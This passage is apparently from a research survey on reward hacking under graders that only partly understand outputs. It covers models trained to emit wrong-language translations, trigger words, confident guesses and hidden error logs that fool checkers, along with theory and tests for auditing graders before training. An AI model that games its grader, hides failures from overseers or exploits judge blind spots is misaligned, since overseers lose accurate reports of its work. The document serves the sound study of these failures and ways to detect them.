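# Reward hacking when the grader only partly understands the output

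## Graders that understand only part of what they judge

In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) trained a translation model using scores from an automatic grader that cannot identify the language of the text it scores. The share of the model's translations in the wrong language rose from 7.67% before training to 92.43% afterwards.

The scorer was MetricX, a model whose scores agreed best with human ratings in a 2024 comparison of such scorers. It captured a great deal about translation but missed one thing, and training taught the model to take advantage of that. This is called reward hacking, where a model in training raises its score without getting better at the task, or while getting worse. Any imperfect grader allows it to some degree, but graders that understand only part of what they read produce it in a particular way. Such graders are common because people now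 train models on work that is hard to check in full, such as text in a language the grader barely knows or a report too long to read.

### The training loop

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, receives a prompt and writes an output. A grader gives the output a numerical score, called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters to make highly rewarded outputs more likely, and the process repeats.

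The policy update uses only the grader's score, so a grader that scores an essay on its argument and one that scores it on its length provide the same training signal if they give the same score. The outputs also change as the policy does, so after a few hundred rounds the grader may be scoring a kind of text that hardly existed when someone chose the grader.

Most of the recent experiments use a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The policy writes several outputs for the same prompt, and the method compares each one's reward $r_i$ with the rest of its group:

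$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The result $A_i$ is the output's advantage. The update makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every output in the group gets the same score, all the advantages are zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. A grader with strong accuracy on a fixed set of answers can therefore still fail in training. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one such grader gave almost identical scores within every group that the researchers sampled from training. A smaller grader gave scores that still distinguished between outputs, and it produced the better policy.

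Dividing by the spread also increases the advantage of an output that is accepted when most of its group is rejected. In a group of eight, with a grader that only accepts or rejects, a single accepted output gets an advantage of about 2.5, but if six are accepted, each gets about 0.5. A trick that fools the grader therefore gets the largest advantage on hard prompts, where honest attempts fail. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) planted such tricks in a small model and then trained it on mathematics problems. The model came to exploit its grader in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems and in none of 12 on easy ones.

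### Who or what does the grading

People can grade outputs, but they are slow, and a training run needs many thousands of verdicts. Trainers often use a reward model instead, which has learned from human or AI preferences to output a score. They can also use a judge, a language model prompted to give a verdict, sometimes criterion by criterion against a written rubric. In mathematics and code, programs can do the grading. An answer checker compares the final answer with a key, and a test suite runs the submitted program on chosen inputs.

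*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of automatic graders, found that rules for matching answers mostly err by rejecting good work, such as "0.5" where the key has "1/2", while judges mostly err by accepting bad work. On one mathematics benchmark, a rule-based checker had 10.4% false rejections and no false acceptances. A language model grading the same benchmark had 16.2% false rejections and 33.6% false acceptances. A reference-free grader, such as the translation scorer, has no correct answer to compare against, so it has to supply all the knowledge itself.

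The true reward, as opposed to the grader's score, is the score an output would get from a check that fully captures what is wanted. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) contains a very simple example. Some multiple-choice questions include a hint that points to one of the answers. On those questions, the training reward is given for the hinted answer and the true reward for the correct one. When the hint is wrong, the two rewards favor different answers, so anyone with the answer key can count how often the policy gave the hinted answer.

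There is usually no answer key. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a study of rubric judges, treats the ideal check as unattainable and uses a stronger "golden" verifier instead, while cautioning that agreeing with this verifier does not make an answer correct. Many measurements of "true" reward also rely on a stand-in and are only as good as that stand-in.

Reward hacking means raising the grader's score while leaving the true reward unchanged or lowering it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) gave the first formal definition, and its results suggest that rewards that can't be hacked are rare. The definition does not require the policy to intend anything or to know that a grader exists. It is enough that wrong-language translations score well and the update therefore makes them more frequent.

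### Partial understanding and where it comes from

A grader has partial understanding when its verdict reflects some of the output's important properties and misses others. Much of what it reflects may be surface features, such as length, fluency, format and a confident tone, which the grader can perceive without following the content. These features are useful evidence in ordinary text because careful writers tend to be fluent and tidy, but they are also easy to produce without care.

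A grader can rely on surface features and still reach the right verdict. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) give the example of two replies to someone whose presentation went terribly. The judge picks the better reply, but it does so because the reply uses a bulleted list, when what makes it better is that it is kinder. A test that records only the verdict marks this judge as correct, even though a policy trained with it would have an incentive to write lists.

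A grader has a blind spot when it systematically misjudges some kind of output. It may accept bad work, as with the wrong-language translations, or reject good work. In experiments from *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026), a strict judge rejected correct answers about the capitals of former states, which taught a model to stop answering such questions. The model's accuracy and abstention rates did not reveal this loss.

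Partial understanding has at least four causes, and it is worth keeping them apart because the cure for one does little for another.

The grader may lack the knowledge needed to judge the output. An extra hour will not help a judge that barely reads Swahili or a generalist marking a specialist's argument in pharmacology.

A grader may have the knowledge to judge an output but lack the time or attention. An accountant who could check a fifty-page report in a week would, given ten minutes, check perhaps only the summary and whether the tables add up.

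A grader may see only part of the work. A log of what an agent did can leave out the step that matters, and a test suite covers only the inputs that somebody thought to include. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that expanded the tests for HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, eighty-fold. Measured success rates dropped by as much as 28.9% because the added tests caught wrong programs that the original tests had passed.

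Finally, a grader may follow each step but be unable to verify the whole. Every line of a long program can look reasonable while the program does the wrong thing. Some graders score a solution step by step. Gupta and Joshi's review describes a training experiment in which 43% of the reward a policy had gained under such a grader disappeared when the researchers rephrased its answers. Formal proof does not entirely remove the problem, because the proof checker Lean can confirm that every step of a proof is valid, but not that the formal statement expresses the intended problem.

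### Between full understanding and none

When a policy is trained under a grader that understands everything, the score is the true reward, and the policy can raise it only by doing better work. If the same policy is trained under a grader that understands nothing, its scores are in effect random. No kind of output earns more than any other on average, so there is nothing to exploit and, in principle, nothing to learn. A grader that understands only part of the output falls between these two.

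(The coin-toss case is messier in practice. Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards raised one model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by 21.4 points on a mathematics benchmark, against 29.1 points with correct rewards. Models from the Llama and OLMo2 families gained little or got worse. Researchers still dispute the reason; one candidate is that the Qwen model had seen the benchmark before.)

The middle grader gives roughly middling results when its errors are random. In one experiment in the same review, a model trained with the rewards of 40% of its questions flipped still reached 72.02% on that benchmark, against 75.85% with clean rewards. But partial understanding usually produces errors that depend on what the output looks like, and a policy can learn to write outputs that look that way. When other researchers built a checker for arithmetic tasks that wrongly accepted answers containing the trigger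 "python", the policy ended at 0.6% correct, against 85.6% with a clean checker. A mostly informative grader can therefore do far more damage than its error rate suggests. This happens only if the policy produces the trigger and gains enough from it to keep using it, and the policy did not exploit a version of the error that fired only half the time.

Partial understanding is the hardest case to notice. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) base their definition of reward hacking on this case. They require the grader's score to correlate with the true reward on the outputs of some ordinary policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the score breaks that correlation and leaves the true reward lower than it was under the ordinary policy. One of their examples is a traffic simulation in which the aim is short commutes and the reward is average speed. Under normal driving,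 higher speeds go with shorter commutes, which is why a designer would choose speed as the reward.

The same reasoning applies to a language model's grader. Before training, someone compares its verdicts with expert opinion on a sample of ordinary outputs. This comparison rules out a grader that understands nothing, but one with partial understanding passes, often by a wide margin, because ordinary outputs seldom depend on the things it doesn't understand.

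The training curve doesn't reveal the problem either. Lai and colleagues trained the same model under two graders whose accuracy on three standard benchmarks differed by at most 0.6 points. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving on outside tests while the other collapsed. The grader used in the run that collapsed had more often been right for bad reasons (in 59.0% of its correct verdicts on one benchmark, against 40.0% for the other grader), though two graders are too few to establish that as the cause. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) argue mathematically that what a trainer observes during such a run is in general not enough to detect the errors that the grader accepts, so some check from outside the training loop is needed.

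### Two numbers that describe a grader

Suppose a grader reads 100 outputs, half of them correct. It scores each one high, middling or low, and accepts only those scored high. The numbers are invented.

| Kind of output | High (accepted) | Middling | Low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40 | 8 | 2 | 50 |
| Wrong, with errors the grader can see | 0 | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Wrong, but fluent and tidy | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

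The false-acceptance rate, which many papers call the false-positive rate, is the share of wrong outputs that the grader accepts. Here it is 10 of 50, or 20%. The rate depends on the grader's threshold for accepting an output.

AUC does not depend on the line. It is the chance that a random correct output scores above a random wrong one, with a tie counting as half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table has 2,500 pairs of one correct and one wrong output. The correct one scores higher in 1,800 of them and ties in 570, so the AUC is (1,800 + 285) / 2,500, or about 0.83, which most people would call decent for a grader.

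Against the slice of visibly wrong outputs alone, the grader's AUC is 0.94. Against the fluent wrong outputs alone, it is 0.40, which is worse than chance, and the false-acceptance rate is 100%. The overall figures look respectable only because the policy that wrote this sample rarely produced fluent wrong outputs. If training leads the policy to write only fluent wrong outputs, the unchanged grader's acceptance rate rises from 50% to 100%, and the true reward is zero.

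### Fixed texts and training runs

A test on fixed texts counts a grader's mistakes on a prepared collection of outputs. It takes little compute and can prove that a flaw exists, but only a training run can show whether a policy will find that flaw. Much of the literature on fooling graders reports only tests on fixed texts.

Lyu and colleagues tested which judge errors a model learns to exploit, using 14 kinds of empty or manipulative answer that judges were known to accept sometimes. Their model almost never wrote such answers unprompted (19 times in 174,760 responses), so they fine-tuned it to produce them at controlled rates. For each kind, they multiplied how often the model produced it by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 main runs where exploitation set in, the model first exploited the kind with the highest product. The kind with the highest false-acceptance rate was exploited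 first in only 6. The judge's ordinary accuracy predicted exploitation worse than chance, with an AUC of 0.379 for telling exploited patterns from the rest. Of two related judges, the more accurate was exploited in all three runs on hard problems and the less accurate in one. These results come from a single small model with planted tricks, so it is unknown how well the product predicts the behaviour of larger models, which may invent their own tricks.

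A fixed collection can also go out of date. Gupta and Joshi cite a reference-free grader that accepted 32% of wrong answers from a weak model and 83% of those from a stronger one. That measurement came from outside reinforcement learning, and graders don't always decay this way in training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) checked 25,600 outputs from a training run against an answer key and found that the average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy.

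A second verdict on the same outputs, from a check the policy is not trained on, makes such a result informative. *SeekJudge* (2026) trains agents that operate a computer, using a model's verdict as the reward and recording a rule-based evaluation alongside it. Over 75 training steps, one grader's pass rate rose 25.0 points more than the rule-based pass rate. For two other graders on the same tasks, the difference was 4.2 and 2.9 points.

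## What theory predicts a policy will do

Suppose a grader judges the content of an answer with probability $k$ and otherwise accepts anything polished. If $c$ is the share of the policy's answers that are correct and $s$ the share that are polished, the share that the grader accepts is on average

$$R = kc + (1-k)s$$

Suppose also that one unit of effort, measured by how far the updates move the policy, raises $c$ by 0.10 or $s$ by 0.40. The difference is plausible because a model that already writes fluent prose needs little training to write more of it, but may need a lot to learn a hard subject.

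Effort on content then returns $0.10k$ and effort on polish returns $0.40(1-k)$. These are equal at $k = 0.8$, and below that threshold polish returns more. At $k = 0.7$ the returns are 0.07 and 0.12, so a grader that reads the content seven times in ten still rewards effort on polish 1.7 times as much as effort on content. The threshold is higher for harder tasks. If a unit of effort raises correctness by only 0.01, polish returns more until $k$ passes 0.976. This fits the result from Lyu and colleagues, whose model exploited its grader on hard problems but not on easy ones.

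But polish can raise acceptance only until every answer is polished. At $k = 0.7$, the grader accepts 27% of answers from a policy with 30% of its answers correct and 20% polished. Two units of effort make every answer polished, which raises acceptance to 51% and leaves accuracy at 30%. After that, the policy can raise acceptance only by improving content. (In GRPO, polish then adds the same expected amount to every reward in the group, so it no longer favours one answer over another.) With enough training, this policy becomes correct as well as polished, though later than it would have without the grader's flaw.

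Harm lasts only when polish and content conflict. An honest "I am unsure" looks less polished than a confident guess. Suppose the admission has a true reward of 0.3, while a guess has a 10% chance of being right and therefore a true reward of 0.1. At $k = 0.7$, the admission receives 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and the guess receives 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.37. The policy learns to guess, and further training does not bring the admissions back unless the policy learns the answers. In general, the policy keeps admitting uncertainty only if the admission's true reward exceeds the guess's by more than $(1-k)/k$, which is 0.43 here and still 0.11 at $k = 0.9$.

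An exploit stronger than polish also does lasting harm. If some piece of text gets an answer accepted even when the grader is judging content, no correct answer can score higher, so training no longer favors correct answers. The arithmetic checker that accepted anything containing "python" had this flaw.

### A grader that rewards what it believes happened

A polished wrong answer succeeds because the grader mistakes it for a correct one. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model of training in which the grader can hold such mistaken beliefs. The grader is a person who compares two runs of an agent. The agent sees everything in its environment, but the person sees only observations, such as a log file, and uses them to form a belief about what happened. The higher a run's expected return (its total reward) under that belief, the more likely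 the person is to prefer it. A reward model learns from these choices and the policy trains on the reward model, as in standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

If a history $s$ always produces the same observations $O(s)$, the reward model learns the return that the person believes in, up to a constant:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s')$$

$G$ is the true return, and $B(s' \mid O(s))$ is the probability that the person assigns to history $s'$ after seeing $O(s)$. $J$ is a policy's average true return, and $J_{\text{obs}}$ is its average believed return. Given unlimited comparisons, RLHF selects a policy that maximises $J_{\text{obs}}$.

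The two averages would be equal if the person knew exactly which policy was acting and reasoned perfectly, because someone who knows that an agent hides its errors does not take a clean log as evidence that the work went well. The harm therefore comes from beliefs that stay fixed while the policy changes. The same problem applies to a judge model whose weights and prompt are fixed.

Lang and colleagues define two ways for a policy to go wrong. A run's overestimation error is the amount by which its believed return exceeds its true return, and its underestimation error is the amount by which its believed return falls short of its true return; each is zero when the error goes the other way. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if its average overestimation error and its believed return are both higher than those of a reference policy. It shows *overjustification* if its average underestimation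 error and its true return are both lower than the reference policy's. An overjustifying policy gives up true return to prove that its work is good, like a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting documenting last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next week's.

Their main theorem assumes that observations are deterministic. It compares a policy that is optimal for $J_{\text{obs}}$ but not for $J$ with one that is optimal for $J$ but not for $J_{\text{obs}}$. Relative to the truly optimal policy, the one that RLHF selects must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason is short. Believed return equals true return plus overestimation minus underestimation:

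$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + \bar{E}^+ - \bar{E}^-$$

If $J_{\text{obs}}$ is higher and $J$ is lower, then either $\bar{E}^+$ has risen or $\bar{E}^-$ has fallen. The same is true of any two checkpoints of a training run between which believed return rose and true return fell. This result does not indicate how large the loss will be.

### Hidden errors and a verbose log

One of their examples is an agent that installs graphics drivers and then CUDA, a package that depends on them. Installing the drivers earns 1 and a working CUDA earns 10. A failed CUDA installation loses 5, and a further $r$ if the agent hid the failure, which it can do by adding a few characters to the command to discard error messages. If the log shows only that the drivers installed, a person reading it cannot tell whether the agent stopped there or hid a failure. Let $p_H$ be the probability this person assigns to a hidden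 failure.

A visible failure gives a total of −4. The person estimates the total for a hidden one as $1 - p_H(5+r)$, so the agent does better by hiding failures whenever $p_H < 5/(5+r)$. With $r = 1$, the person has to be more than 83% sure of a hidden failure before the agent does better by showing its errors.

The table shows the returns for $r = 1$, first when CUDA installs half the time and the person's suspicion is 0.5, then when it installs one time in ten and the suspicion is 0.9.

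| After installing the drivers, the agent | True return (success 0.5) | Believed return (suspicion 0.5) | True return (success 0.1) | Believed return (suspicion 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| installs CUDA and shows errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| installs CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.86 |

In the first case, RLHF selects the agent that hides its errors, which is deceptive inflation. In the second, the person's suspicion removes the incentive to hide errors, but the result is worse. The best policy is to stop after installing the drivers, but stopping now looks to the person as if the agent is hiding an error. The agent instead attempts an installation that will almost certainly fail and leaves the errors visible, because the person scores a visible failure higher than missing output. This is overjustification. Telling a grader to be more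 sceptical can therefore replace one failure with the other.

In their other example, the agent installs Python and may then install NumPy, a numerical library. By default, the NumPy installer logs only failures. A verbose option also logs success, but the person dislikes the long log. If the default log doesn't mention NumPy, the agent either installed it successfully or skipped it. A trusting person assumes that it installed, so the agent does best by skipping it and taking the credit. If the person is distrustful, the agent does best with the verbose option. With an even chance of success and a penalty of 1 for the long log, the agent switches between these policies at a trust level of 0.3. Installing NumPy with the default log is actually the best policy, but RLHF does not select it at any level of trust, except in exact ties.

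Lang and colleagues also ran both examples with a simulated person, and the learned policies switched behavior almost exactly at the thresholds the formulas predicted. The environments had only about seven states and no language model. The results confirm the algebra, but they can't show how often a real policy will find an equivalent of hiding its errors.

### When the true reward can still be recovered

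Standard RLHF treats a person's choices as judgements of what really happened. A learner given the person's beliefs could do better by treating each choice as a judgement of what the person thought they saw. Lang and colleagues prove that if the learner is given these beliefs exactly, the comparisons determine the true return up to a constant and an element of a set called the ambiguity, $\ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma$. This set contains every change to the return that some reward function could produce and that averages to zero under each of the person's beliefs. No amount of feedback can reveal such a change.

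The ambiguity is zero in the NumPy example but not in the CUDA one, because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was suppressing errors. The true value of both outcomes is 11. If the person thinks them equally likely, the feedback would be the same if success without suppression were worth 1 and success with suppression were worth 21. A learner that settled on those values would train the agent to hide errors. In a test on four settings of the two examples, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while a learner that knew the person's beliefs found it in three. The paper attributes one of those three successes to luck, since ambiguity remained in that setting.

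They also prove that if there is no ambiguity, a small error about the person's beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred return. Even a correct model of those beliefs doesn't guarantee safety when there is ambiguity. In one constructed case, a return function that fits all the feedback leads to a worse policy than ordinary RLHF does.

In practice, nobody holds a probability distribution over everything an agent might have done. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) instead describes a belief as a list of features, each with a strength. This version also covers a grader that sees the entire output but fails to understand it, as is usual for a language model judge.

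The paper's example is a person who reviews code and cares about four features, including whether the code is valid and whether it has a security vulnerability. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that validity is worth 4 and a vulnerability −10. If the reviewer misses the vulnerability in a valid block, the block gets a 4. If the reviewer never notices a vulnerability in any block, the feedback is consistent with any value for vulnerabilities, including a positive one. Now add a valid block whose vulnerability the reviewer does notice, and which therefore scores −6. A learner that knows what the reviewer noticed in each block can subtract the first score from the second and recover the −10, even though the first score was mistaken.

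The general condition is that the grader's beliefs about the features of the reviewed examples span the features of everything the policy could produce. This separates properties that the grader sometimes misses, which the learner can in principle correct for, from properties that it never perceives. When the grader never perceives a property, its verdicts contain nothing the learner can use to correct for it, and only outside information helps, such as another grader or prior knowledge of what the person values.

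Nobody can list the features a person actually uses to form beliefs, but Lang and Forré prove that a substitute model of those beliefs is sufficient if it can represent everything the true one can and leaves no ambiguity. They suggest building the substitute from the internal features of a large language model, but did not test this. The approach needs a model that can predict what the grader believes as well as what is true.

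### Older results on incomplete measurement

Economists have studied this problem in employee pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, begin with proposals to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, writing and creative thinking, which the tests did not measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom model a worker who divides effort among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure, and ask how much the employer should pay for measured performance.

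It can be best not to reward the measurable part of a task at all. If a homeowner can measure a building contractor's punctuality but not their attention to detail, and a job done without attention to detail is worthless, Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract within their model is a fixed wage. Any bonus for punctuality would draw all the contractor's effort there. The proof assumes that the burden of the work depends only on the contractor's total effort, however it is divided. It also assumes that the contractor willingly does some work without a bonus and is content to divide that work as the homeowner asks.

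The result changes if the tasks help each other. Two tasks are substitutes, in the usage that *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) follows, when effort on one raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, and complements when it lowers that cost. For the teachers, the best bonus for basic skills is proportional to

$$B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

$B_1$ and $B_2$ are the marginal values of teaching basic skills and higher skills. $C_{12}$ measures how much the marginal cost of teaching one rises with effort on the other, and $C_{22}$ measures how quickly the marginal cost of teaching higher skills rises with the amount taught. If the two kinds of teaching are complements, $C_{12}$ is negative and the employer should pay more for test scores than the value of basic skills alone would justify.

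This theory applies only partly to language models. A policy has no aversion to effort or risk, and a fixed wage would not train it, because equal rewards give zero advantages in GRPO. The nearest equivalent to a fixed wage is not training on this grader. That is sometimes the right decision, because a model may already disclose its uncertainty without being rewarded for it. The sign of $C_{12}$ is also unknown in advance. Rewarding visible reasoning may improve the hidden part of the work too, or it may teach the policy to write reasoning that only looks right.

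Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt the theory to reward models. A policy divides a fixed budget of effort among qualities of its output. Quality $i$ has a true weight $w_i$ and, if the grader can perceive it, a weight $r_i$ in the reward. The policy acts on a mixture of the two, with $\lambda$ the share that comes from the grader. Their distortion index is the policy's weight divided by the true one:

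$$D_i = \lambda\,\frac{r_i}{w_i} + (1-\lambda)$$

For a quality the grader can't perceive, the first term is zero and the index takes its lowest possible value, $1-\lambda$. The policy provably puts no more effort into such qualities than is ideal, and usually less. A trainer could estimate the $r_i$ before training by changing one feature of an output at a time and seeing how the score changes.

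A quality with an index above 1 can still get too little effort, although Wang and Huang state that it gets too much. For example, suppose three equally valuable qualities have indices of 1.1, 10 and 0.5, and the level of each grows with the square root of the effort spent on it. The policy then spends only 1.2% of its effort on the first quality, against an ideal of 33%, because nearly all the effort goes to the second. The index is still useful for comparing qualities.

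They acknowledge that effort on visible qualities can also improve hidden ones, which reduces the distortion without removing it. Their model does not apply if the grader covers every quality, as in some formal verification, or if the policy does not respond to the grader. They also conjecture that a sufficiently capable policy would gain by making its outputs harder to assess. They have not fully proved this, and it goes beyond splitting a fixed budget among fixed qualities.

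*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a more pessimistic result for an agent that optimises a reward omitting some of the attributes people care about. In one example, people value a recommendation system's advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but its designers reward only the first two. True utility is the sum of all four attributes, and because attention is limited, their squares can add up to at most 100.

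Suppose the system's four attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a true utility of 16, and none can fall below zero. Both the starting values and the floor are invented for this example. As the system raises the two rewarded attributes at the expense of the others, it can pass through 5, 5, 5 and 5, where utility reaches its maximum of 20. The reward is still rising at that point, so the system continues to 7.07, 7.07, 0 and 0, where utility is 14.1, a loss that the real gains early on gave no warning of.

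Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if an agent's reward omits some of the attributes that determine true utility, and the agent converges to any state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. They also give the condition under which true utility must fall below any given level: moving far enough in any direction becomes impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute has a low enough minimum. The results assume that increasing one attribute eventually requires decreasing another and that the agent optimises its reward completely.

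These assumptions fit language models poorly. Early in training, a policy is usually far from any limit on what it can do, so it may improve visible and hidden qualities together. Training runs stop, and many penalise the policy for drifting from its starting point. Accuracy can't fall below zero, although damage outside the benchmark may have no lower limit. The theorem also requires the reward to ignore the omitted attributes entirely, whereas the grader with $k = 0.7$ still gives some reward for content. The theorem is therefore a better guide to particular subsets of outputs than to all of them. For example, a judge that reads English well and Swahili hardly at all leaves the content of the Swahili answers out of the reward.

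The same model suggests that every gain in reward would be a true gain if the agent could keep the omitted attributes where they were. People could instead revise the reward as they watch the agent, always including what currently matters most. This guarantees improvement only if the agent changes things slowly enough for people to react and gives up omitted attributes only in exchange for rewarded ones.

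### Predictions for a training run

All of these models predict that acceptance can rise without accuracy rising, but they differ on what happens next. If the grader merely over-rewards polish, accuracy should start to climb once the policy can gain no more reward from polish. If polish and content conflict, the gap between acceptance and accuracy should persist. If the reward omits some attributes, accuracy may rise at first and then fall while the reward keeps improving, so accuracy gains in the first few hundred steps are weak evidence of how training will turn out.

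Theory predicts that a policy will stop producing good work that the grader cannot recognise. GRPO gives a correct answer that the grader rejects the same advantage as a rejected wrong answer, which is −1 in a group of eight with four acceptances. Quiet but successful installations and honest admissions of doubt should disappear for the same reason if the grader rejects them. If such answers were rare to begin with, losing them may barely change overall accuracy, so it is better to look for the loss in the slice of data where the grader is weakest.

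The visible feature that is easiest to exploit should increase first. How easy it is depends on how strongly the grader responds to the feature and how readily the policy can produce more of it, much like the two factors that Lyu and colleagues multiplied. Before the run, a trainer can estimate both for length, formatting and confident wording, write down the order in which these features should increase, and then compare it with the logs. The feature also needs room to grow, and a policy that already writes fluently has little fluency left to gain. If correctness improves first, either the grader reads content well enough to be above the break-even point or the policy was already as polished as this grader could reward.

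## Testing what a grader understands before training

The outcome of a training run depends heavily on how much of the content the grader can follow, which a trainer can estimate beforehand from a few hundred labelled outputs. The trainer collects outputs from the policy before training, labels a sample with a trustworthy check, and computes AUC and the false-acceptance rate for each slice. The trainer then tests edited pairs in which only the content or only the surface changes, and tries asking the grader other questions. None of this needs a training run, but there is less evidence that the results predict what happens in one.

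### Outputs and labels

A grader's benchmark scores come from other models' outputs, and it may do worse on the outputs it will score in training. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured the same judges on answers to school mathematics problems from two small policies. One judge had an AUC of 0.740 on the weaker policy's answers and 0.677 on the stronger policy's. At thresholds that passed 80% of correct answers, it passed 45% of the weaker policy's wrong answers and 56% of the stronger policy's. The sample used to test a grader should therefore come from the policy that will be trained, at the temperature (the setting for randomness) that training will use.

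The labels can come from an answer key, an expert with enough time, or a stronger model that people have checked first. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, had GPT-4o label 8,000 mathematics answers with the correct answer in view, and compared its labels with two people's on a separate 1,000 answers. Agreement was 0.93 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

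Even a script that compares answers with a key needs to be checked before training. When a solution had no marked final answer, Wang's script used the last number, so it would read "240 oysters in 2 hours" as 2. Of 300 answers that the judges had accepted and the script had scored as wrong, 17 were right.

Labels can also be too easy to guess. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) correctly predicted 55% to 67% of the labels in five public test sets from surface form alone. The designers of one set, RewardBench, had tried to control for length by ensuring that the better response was never the longer one. The shorter response was then correct in 59.7% of pairs, so a judge that favored short responses would have looked competent. A trainer can run the same check by fitting a small predictor on length, formatting and other surface features. If the grader's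 AUC is no higher than this predictor's, the test is no evidence that the grader follows the content.

### Error rates for each slice

An overall AUC can hide large differences in how well a grader handles different kinds of output. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar (2026) scored explanations that language models had written for people whose requests a rule system had denied. An explanation counted as good if changing the facts it cited could get the request approved. One obvious check is whether the explanation names a reason that caused the denial. For small open models, that check had an AUC of 0.93 when the denial had one reason and 0.49 when it had several.

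The best slices follow suspected gaps in the grader, such as language, subject, difficulty or the number of conditions an answer must satisfy. Computing AUC separately within each prompt also helps, because GRPO only compares outputs to the same prompt. For example, a judge might give every answer to an easy problem 0.9 and every answer to a hard one 0.2. If 90% of the easy answers and 10% of the hard ones are correct, and there are equal numbers of each, the judge's pooled AUC is 0.90, but its AUC within each problem is 0.5 and the policy learns nothing from its scores.

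False-acceptance rates are only comparable at matched thresholds. Wang's rule, which sets the threshold where the grader accepts 80% of correct answers, is a sensible default. Plain accuracy is a poor substitute, because a policy can turn wrongful acceptances into reward, and two judges with the same accuracy can therefore carry very different risks. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, gave ten models the correct answers to 600 very hard exam questions and asked them to mark another model's attempts. Average accuracy was 96.5% and hardly changed with the design of the judge. Leniency, the share of a judge's errors that were wrongful acceptances, fell by 28.9 percentage points with detailed prompts and differed by up to 56.1 points between models.

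A grader's errors may all be in the same direction. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial safety judge on responses that people had labelled. It confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses as safe and never confidently flagged a harmless one. Average accuracy would not have revealed this imbalance, which means a policy trained with that judge could be rewarded for some harmful responses.

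Error rates measured on small slices of the data have wide confidence intervals. If a grader accepts 10 of 50 wrong outputs, the 95% interval for its false-acceptance rate runs from about 11% to 33%. If it accepts none of 50, a true rate of nearly 6% is still plausible. A kind of mistake that the untrained policy almost never makes won't be in the sample, so someone has to construct examples of it.

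### Pairs that differ in one respect

Editing an output's content while holding its presentation fixed, or the reverse, shows which of the two a grader responds to. Chen and colleagues define two rates for this. If $J(x)$ is the judge's verdict on output $x$,

$$S = \Pr[J(x) = J(x')] \text{ after an edit to the surface}, \qquad R = \Pr[J(x) \neq J(x')] \text{ after an edit to the content}$$

Both $S$ and $R$ should be high. A judge that always returns the same verdict has a perfect $S$ and an $R$ of zero, while one that changes its verdict after any edit has a perfect $R$ and an $S$ of zero, so neither rate is enough to assess a judge alone. Most earlier work on judge bias measured only $S$.

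Chen and colleagues asked judges whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence. A surface edit to the claim might reorder its clauses. A content edit might change a method that "may improve performance" in one river basin to one that improves it in all basins, or add "substantially and consistently". Human annotators, rather than another model, decided which edits changed the correct verdict. Seven judges averaged 0.945 on $S$, which means they kept their verdicts steady under surface edits, but only 0.319 on $R$, which means they missed about two thirds of the edits that mattered. They noticed when a claim was broadened to more cases 12 percentage points more often than when it was made to sound more certain. A policy trained on such a judge could therefore make its claims sound more certain with little risk of being caught.

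The same test is easy to apply to code and translations. In code, the surface edit could be renaming variables, and the content edit could be changing "less than" to "less than or equal to". In a translation, a surface edit could reorder a sentence and a content edit could change a dose. When the reward is a graded score, how much the score changes is also worth recording.

Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, built a more elaborate set of controls for one error, citing a document that a newer one has replaced. They used the numbered documents that define internet standards, whose publisher records which document replaces or updates which. Each question asked which document specified some topic on a given date. For each of 48 replacements they wrote an answer citing the old document, which was wrong, and the following three answers, which were right:

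- one citing the new document;
- one citing the old document, but for a date before the new one existed;
- one citing an older document, from another pair, that a newer one had updated without replacing.

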